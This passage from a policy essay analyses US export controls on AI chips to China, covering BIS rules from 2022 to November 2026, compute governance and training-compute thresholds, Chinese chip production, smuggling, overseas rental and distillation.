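Nvidia designed around this rule too. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it misses the lower band by 32 TPP points on one test and by about 0.3 in density on the other. It also has about twice the A100's memory bandwidth, which neither rule measured. Much of the time a language model takes to generate text is spent moving data from memory, so a chip with weak arithmetic can still be good at inference.

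The 2022 chip controls applied to China. BIS's 2023 rule also extended them to dozens of other countries and to companies based in, or with parent companies in, arms-embargoed countries, wherever those companies operated. The Commerce Department had wanted to keep permitting a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and three other departments overruled it.

### Where policy left CSET's advice

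Khan and Flynn had recommended refusing China chipmaking equipment while continuing to sell it chips. They thought China would find advanced factories "nearly impossible to develop or maintain" without machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, so Chinese companies would keep buying chips from abroad. They argued that this dependence would let democracies use targeted controls to refuse chips for particular uses, such as weapons and surveillance, or to particular buyers.

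CSET repeated the advice in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which recommended "maintaining China's dependence" on imports of advanced chips, especially those used for AI. An embargo on AI chips reduces that dependence because it gives Chinese buyers a reason to find other suppliers.

The October 2022 rule followed CSET's advice on chipmaking equipment but rejected much of its advice on chips. BIS blocked sales of the most powerful chips to all of China, including companies with no known military connection. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that this broad scope was one of the biggest surprises. Nvidia could still sell weaker chips to China, so the rule did not reject all of CSET's advice on chips.

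The rule's justification for limiting American engineers helps explain the change. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it harder to tell which items have a forbidden use. Targeted controls on chips fail for the same reason if officials can't tell military users from civilian ones. The goal had also changed. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Selling a Chinese company the chips to train a better AI model works against that goal, even if the company has no link to the army.

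Khan and Flynn's plan has a serious weakness because its leverage works only if officials can check what buyers do with chips after delivery, and training AI for a shopping site looks much like training it for an army. The embargo has the opposite weakness because it uses all the leverage at once.

### From worldwide quotas to the H200

Later rules extended the controls to new parts of the supply chain. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and widened its reach over foreign-made equipment. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies had nearly unrestricted access, while China and other arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. The countries in between received quotas, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts at 790 million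 TPP each, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. BIS announced in May 2025, under President Trump, that it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip with the same memory or data-exchange bandwidth. In August the administration let Nvidia resume sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told The Wire China that the August decision gave China "a bridge" from its present shortage to self-reliance.

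In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, this time for a 25 percent share. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the conditions in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 threshold. AMD's MI325X, an example given in the rule, has a TPP of about 20,900.

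Sellers must meet several conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and they may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the seller must list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

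This is closer in form to Khan and Flynn's advice than anything since 2022, because the United States sells the chips, checks the customer and keeps its controls on equipment. But half of the conditions are instead meant to keep China from getting chips that American companies want. The chips on offer are also far more powerful than the A100, which BIS set out to block in 2022.

The newest rule deals with chips that never enter China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China or another arms-embargoed country. The bureau will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and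 social media. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the rule on November 16 and it took effect on publication on November 19. The law firm says "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or in several that work as one. Converted using Perkins Coie's figures, that is about 760 high-end GPUs.

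The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Finally, the rule repeals the diffusion rule. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own rule, and it suggests that BIS was not the one pushing for it.

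### Compute governance

A limit on total computing power, wherever the chips are, is a form of compute governance, which means regulating AI by controlling computing power or knowing who has it. The idea predates Khan and Mann's work. Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) examined how chip supply chains might shape AI and its risks. The most systematic statement of the idea is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms.

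Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw many megawatts. It is excludable because a supplier can withhold chips and a cloud provider can close an account, while nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips, look up their speeds and estimate how much calculation they could have done. A handful of companies dominate several stages of its supply chain.

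Governments can also use these properties for purposes unrelated to China. Sastry and colleagues discuss registers of large chip purchases, public computing for researchers, and cutting off computing access for developers that break safety rules. They also warn that such powers could invade privacy or entrench whoever holds them, and they advise against regulating small-scale computing.

The last property, the concentrated supply chain, matches premise 3 but leaves out the geography. Excludability is close to premise 4, Khan and Mann's claim that hardware is a better target than software, data or algorithms. Detectability gives a further reason to believe that claim. Quantifiability has no real counterpart in the 2020 argument, although every BIS threshold relies on it.

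Detection and counting don't depend on premise 2, the claim that older chips are ruinously expensive. Inefficient old chips draw more power for the same work, which would make their owner easier to find. A regulator who wants to know which companies are training large models doesn't need CSET's cost estimates, only premise 1, that leading AI takes a great deal of computation. Exclusion and concentrated supply do depend on some version of premise 2, because neither gives a regulator much power over someone with an affordable substitute.

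### The dispute over compute thresholds

Because the computation used to train a model can be measured, policymakers have used it to decide which models to regulate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

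An estimate needs only two numbers. For a standard language model,

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are essentially the model's weights and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The same arithmetic shows how low the BIS limit on overseas data centres is. If 760 H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-digit numbers for 90 days, they perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the European threshold.

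Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, which doesn't count toward its training compute. Hooker thinks fixed compute thresholds will therefore miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones.

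One of Hooker's examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model about 22 times its size released the year before. The difference in size exaggerates the difference in training compute, because Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the formula, they took roughly 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 operations, a difference of about five times. Even so, a fivefold reduction in training compute in well under a year is a real problem for a threshold fixed in law, because the models that fall below it become more capable every year.

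The best reply is to give the threshold a smaller role. Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute should be a first filter for selecting models to examine more closely, and shouldn't by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. A compute threshold also spares the many small developers who could never afford to train a model above it.

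Hooker proposes thresholds that move with the field and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Both are compatible with Heim and Koessler's reply, and the AI Act already partly provides for them. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of users. The remaining disagreement is about small models. If a model trained with little compute can be as dangerous as one trained with much more, an initial filter based on compute will never select it for testing, and Heim and Koessler's only answer is to use other filters as well.

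## Whether denying chips denies capability

The October 2022 controls are now four years old, long enough to check premises 3 and 1 against what has happened. If China can replace the chips it can no longer buy, or can build good AI without them, an embargo costs American companies money and does little to slow Chinese AI.

### What China can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. An Ascend chip needs both a processor, which SMIC makes on a 7 nm process, and high-bandwidth memory. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints its finest patterns in several passes with older machines, and each pass adds cost and defects. In December 2025 the teardown firm TechInsights found that SMIC had developed a denser process, N+3, but that it was still much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

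*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gathered outside estimates of chip output for IFP. The paper is not a neutral source, because Khan had a part in both the CSET argument and the controls, but most of its production figures come from banks, journalists and industry analysts. The estimates suggest that only 5 to 20 percent of Ascend chips work when they leave the factory, compared with a likely 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. To compare chips with different computing power, the table converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's flagship B300.

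| Output in B300-equivalents | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 40,000 to 146,000 | 62,000 to 160,000 |
| American companies, mostly using foundries abroad | 3.67 million | 6.89 million |
| Huawei's output as a share of American output | 1 to 4% | 1 to 2% |

IFP later quoted these percentages as China's whole output, but they cover Huawei alone. One bank estimates that the other Chinese designers together make about half as much as Huawei. Including them raises the range to roughly 1.6 to 6 percent for 2025 and 1.4 to 3.5 percent for 2026.

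Even that may overstate what Chinese factories can make. When Adamson and colleagues wrote, every Ascend chip known to have been taken apart contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had illicitly obtained 2.9 million processors from TSMC through 2024, enough for 290,000 B300-equivalents, more than all Chinese companies were expected to produce in 2025 or 2026.

Memory may be the tighter limit. Analysts expected CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, to produce 2.2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or 55,000 B300-equivalents. That forecast looks optimistic, because *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. But Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it, and outsiders can't be sure how much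 it has.

Chip design is moving faster than manufacturing. In December 2025, IFP expected no Chinese rival to Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has since brought the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by three quarters. Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up.

### The gap in national compute

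With no exports and no smuggling, Adamson and colleagues calculate that the United States would get 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. They assume that American buyers take three-quarters of American companies' chips. For China, they average two forecasts of Huawei's output and add half for other designers:

(0.75 × 6.89 million) / 167,000 ≈ 31.

The average combines two Huawei forecasts that differ widely. The lower one alone gives a lead of about 56 times, and the higher one gives about 22. IFP's later range of 21 to 49 times instead reflects uncertainty about how much American developers will use Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic. IFP assumed that Chinese chips would lack this feature in 2026, but Huawei had already announced the Ascend 950 series for that year, with support for 4-bit formats, so the top of the range may be too high. Both reports also assume that the allies maintain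 and strengthen their controls on chipmaking equipment.

All these ratios count a single year's new chips. The American lead in installed AI supercomputing power was only about fivefold in 2025, because China still had chips it had bought in earlier years. Installed computing power will reflect the larger ratio only after several years of such unequal production.

In its summary, IFP also estimated that unlimited H200 sales would shrink the American lead to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The body of the report gives two ranges, 4.0 to 1.3 and 6.7 to 2.1, and labels both as 4-bit arithmetic, though the first is presumably for 8-bit. Either way, unlimited sales would remove most of the lead. The January 2026 rule caps sales, so these figures don't describe current policy.

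### The ten-year forecast so far

Khan's forecast of "at least a decade" has failed if read literally as a forecast about chips, because SMIC's 7 nm process is two generations beyond the brief's 16 nm threshold. But the forecast depended on the allies acting together, which they did late and incompletely. In October 2025, ASML could still sell most Chinese buyers a machine that can be used to make 7 nm chips, according to Adamson and colleagues.

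Khan's 2019 forecast that China would lack a competitive photolithography industry for ten years has been more accurate. Six years later, Chinese companies had no share of the market for immersion machines, the type SMIC relies on, and were testing a prototype for 28 nm chips. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, 15 years after ASML sold its first immersion machine.

China is also trying to move straight to extreme ultraviolet lithography. Reuters reported in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips* (2025) that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine. It generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not made working chips. The government wanted it to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even if it succeeded in 2028, China would still be far from having a competitive industry, so the 2019 forecast will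 probably hold. Premise 3 therefore remains true as a claim about volume, since China can make advanced AI chips but not nearly enough of them.

### Smuggling

China can use smuggled chips as well as those it makes. CNAS estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Adamson and colleagues treat these as H100s, which makes the median about 4 percent of American output in 2024, and they assume the same share for 2026.

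The table repeats their calculation for other points in CNAS's range, using 300,000 as an example of a high figure. It assumes that smuggling doesn't reduce the supply of chips to American buyers.

| Chips smuggled in 2024 | Smuggled in 2026 at the same share (B300-equivalents) | China's total for 2026 | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 167,000 | 31 times |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 187,000 | 28 times |
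| 140,000 | 276,000 | 443,000 | 12 times |
| 300,000 | 592,000 | 759,000 | 7 times |

At CNAS's median estimate of smuggling, China would get more computing power from smuggled chips than from chips made in its own factories. The size of the American lead therefore depends heavily on how many chips are smuggled, which nobody knows well.

Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to the Republican majority in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). But on 3 December 2026 he told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese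 national over 917 smuggled servers. If each held eight chips, that case would involve about 7,300 chips, or a twentieth of CNAS's median estimate of chips smuggled in a year.

### Renting, and the Megaspeed case

Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, and neither happens when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia. The company sends its data and code over the internet, trains the model there and downloads the result. A model with 671 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 671 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard disk. The 2023 rules covered data centres that Chinese companies owned abroad, but not those where they were only customers. The rule of November 2026 is meant to close this gap by making the licence depend on who will use the data centre.

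Renting out chips leaves some control with the seller's side because, unlike with smuggled chips, the provider can cut off a customer's access. But doing so doesn't recover a model the customer has already trained.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, shows how large this business became. It grew into Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia. Reuters reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in contracts from 2024 and 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Some of the largest involve Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of China's Alibaba. Apex's agreements cover computing capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

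One Apex order was for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion, or about $3.45 million each. That price suggests racks of 72 chips, or nearly 32,000 chips in all. Depending on the Blackwell model, the chips would equal between an eighth and a half of Huawei's expected output for 2026. The records show orders and deposits but not what Megaspeed delivered.

American officials suspect Megaspeed of helping to move the hardware itself into China, which is more serious than renting. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, federal agents inspected Megaspeed in person and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the government blacklisted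 Megaspeed and Apex over possible diversion.

The public evidence of diversion by Megaspeed is thinner. Reuters found nothing in the records that showed hardware reaching China, and the records don't identify who used the computing power. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. That puts restricted chips inside China, but her link to the site doesn't prove that Megaspeed supplied them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

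The lawful rental business may matter more to premise 3 than the criminal case. If Chinese developers could legally rent Blackwells in Southeast Asia until last month, the controls were denying them much less computing power than the production figures imply.

### DeepSeek and the need for compute

The best-known objection to premise 1 is based on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models nearly matched the best American models around the start of 2025. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 matched or beat on many tests.

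V3 shows that good engineering can replace a lot of computation, but DeepSeek still relied on advanced chips. The H800, legal to export until October 2023, had the H100's computing speed. The $5.6 million is a notional rental cost for the chips that leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek also had cloud access to Blackwells, according to IFP, and failed to complete a later training run when the Chinese government made it use Huawei's chips. In an interview ChinaTalk translated in 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the embargo on advanced chips was a problem and money was not.

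A more general reply is that efficiency gains also help developers who have more compute. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that a better method lets more developers reach a given level of capability, and also lets the developers with the most hardware go further than before. If everyone learns the method, a developer with ten times as much hardware as a rival keeps that advantage.

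This reply defends export controls as a way to stay ahead of China. It is a much weaker defense of using them to keep China from ever gaining a particular dangerous capability, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling.

It also leaves something to explain. China's best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best American models by months in 2026. That seems a small lag for such a large difference in hardware. But the frontier moves quickly, so a large gap in compute translates into a short gap in time. If developers share the same methods, then

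lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute).

Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used in frontier training runs grows at least fourfold a year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these rates give twelvefold annual growth in effective computation. At that rate, a fivefold gap, the estimated lead in installed capacity, is a lag of about 8 months, and a 31-fold gap is a lag of about 17 months. These figures are rough, because a national total isn't the size of one training run and the growth rates predate this year's models. Still, a lag of months is about what one would expect from premise 1.

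A country without the newest chips seems to fall perhaps a year behind its rivals and to lose the capacity to run its models for as many users, agents and experiments as they can. The loss of capacity grows in direct proportion to the shortage of chips. Khan and Mann, however, wrote as if such a country would drop out of the AI race.

### Copying the outputs

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from someone else's chips. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the computation needed to develop it, and the model's outputs can cross borders as text. The developer using distillation still needs chips to train its own model and serve users, but it can skip much of the trial and error.

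On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

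According to Reuters, an American official said that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Washington is right, Chinese models partly reflect American compute, which supports premise 1 but makes hardware controls less effective. A developer would also find it hard to overtake its rivals through distillation, since it needs their better models to copy from.

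### Selling or denying

Critics think the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to prevent. Nvidia earned about 26 percent of its revenue in China before the 2022 restrictions. Critics argue that an embargo hands those customers to Huawei, giving it money for research and expert users who can find faults in its software. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and its rival Cambricon should gain a much larger share of the domestic market. Jensen Huang also argued in a statement to the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

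This is close to Khan and Flynn's 2020 advice to keep China dependent on imported chips. Khan now argues against selling China advanced chips, partly because China seems determined to replace them with its own whatever the United States does.

There is good evidence that Beijing chose self-sufficiency early. Its "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015, and Gregory Allen has identified the 2018 ban on supplying ZTE as a turning point for Chinese chip policy, four years before the controls on AI chips. Janet Egan of CNAS makes a similar case in *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025). Chinese regulators also barred purchases of Nvidia's H20 in 2025, after Washington had agreed to allow its sale. But an early decision doesn't show how fast China would have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls. The ZTE ban was itself an American export restriction, so the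 2018 date partly supports the critics.

IFP's second argument is that selling chips to China would add to the country's compute. Huawei can already sell everything it makes, so an imported H200 would go to a buyer who would otherwise go without. IFP accepts that a total ban might push Huawei's chips towards expert developers such as DeepSeek, who would improve its software. It replies that Beijing is arranging this anyway, and that better software is of little use without chips to run it. Huawei's admission in September that supply was short supports IFP's argument. But the argument depends on Beijing letting companies buy imported chips, and its ban on the H20 shows that it sometimes won't.

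If sales slow China's drive for self-sufficiency, as critics argue, Huawei's orders and SMIC's spending on new capacity should weaken when Nvidia can sell and strengthen when it can't. If the bans and reopenings of 2025 and 2026 don't change either trend, the critics are probably wrong about what drives self-sufficiency. Unsold Ascend chips in a year of large H200 imports would count against IFP, because they would mean that imports were replacing Chinese chips.

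It will take longer to find out whether denying chips limits capability. The November 2026 rule should reduce overseas renting, and the difference in chip production should gradually widen the gap in installed compute. If premise 1 is right, the lag of Chinese models should then grow towards a year or more. If they stay within a few months while their developers have far less compute and less access to American models' outputs, compute limits AI much less than Khan and Mann believed.
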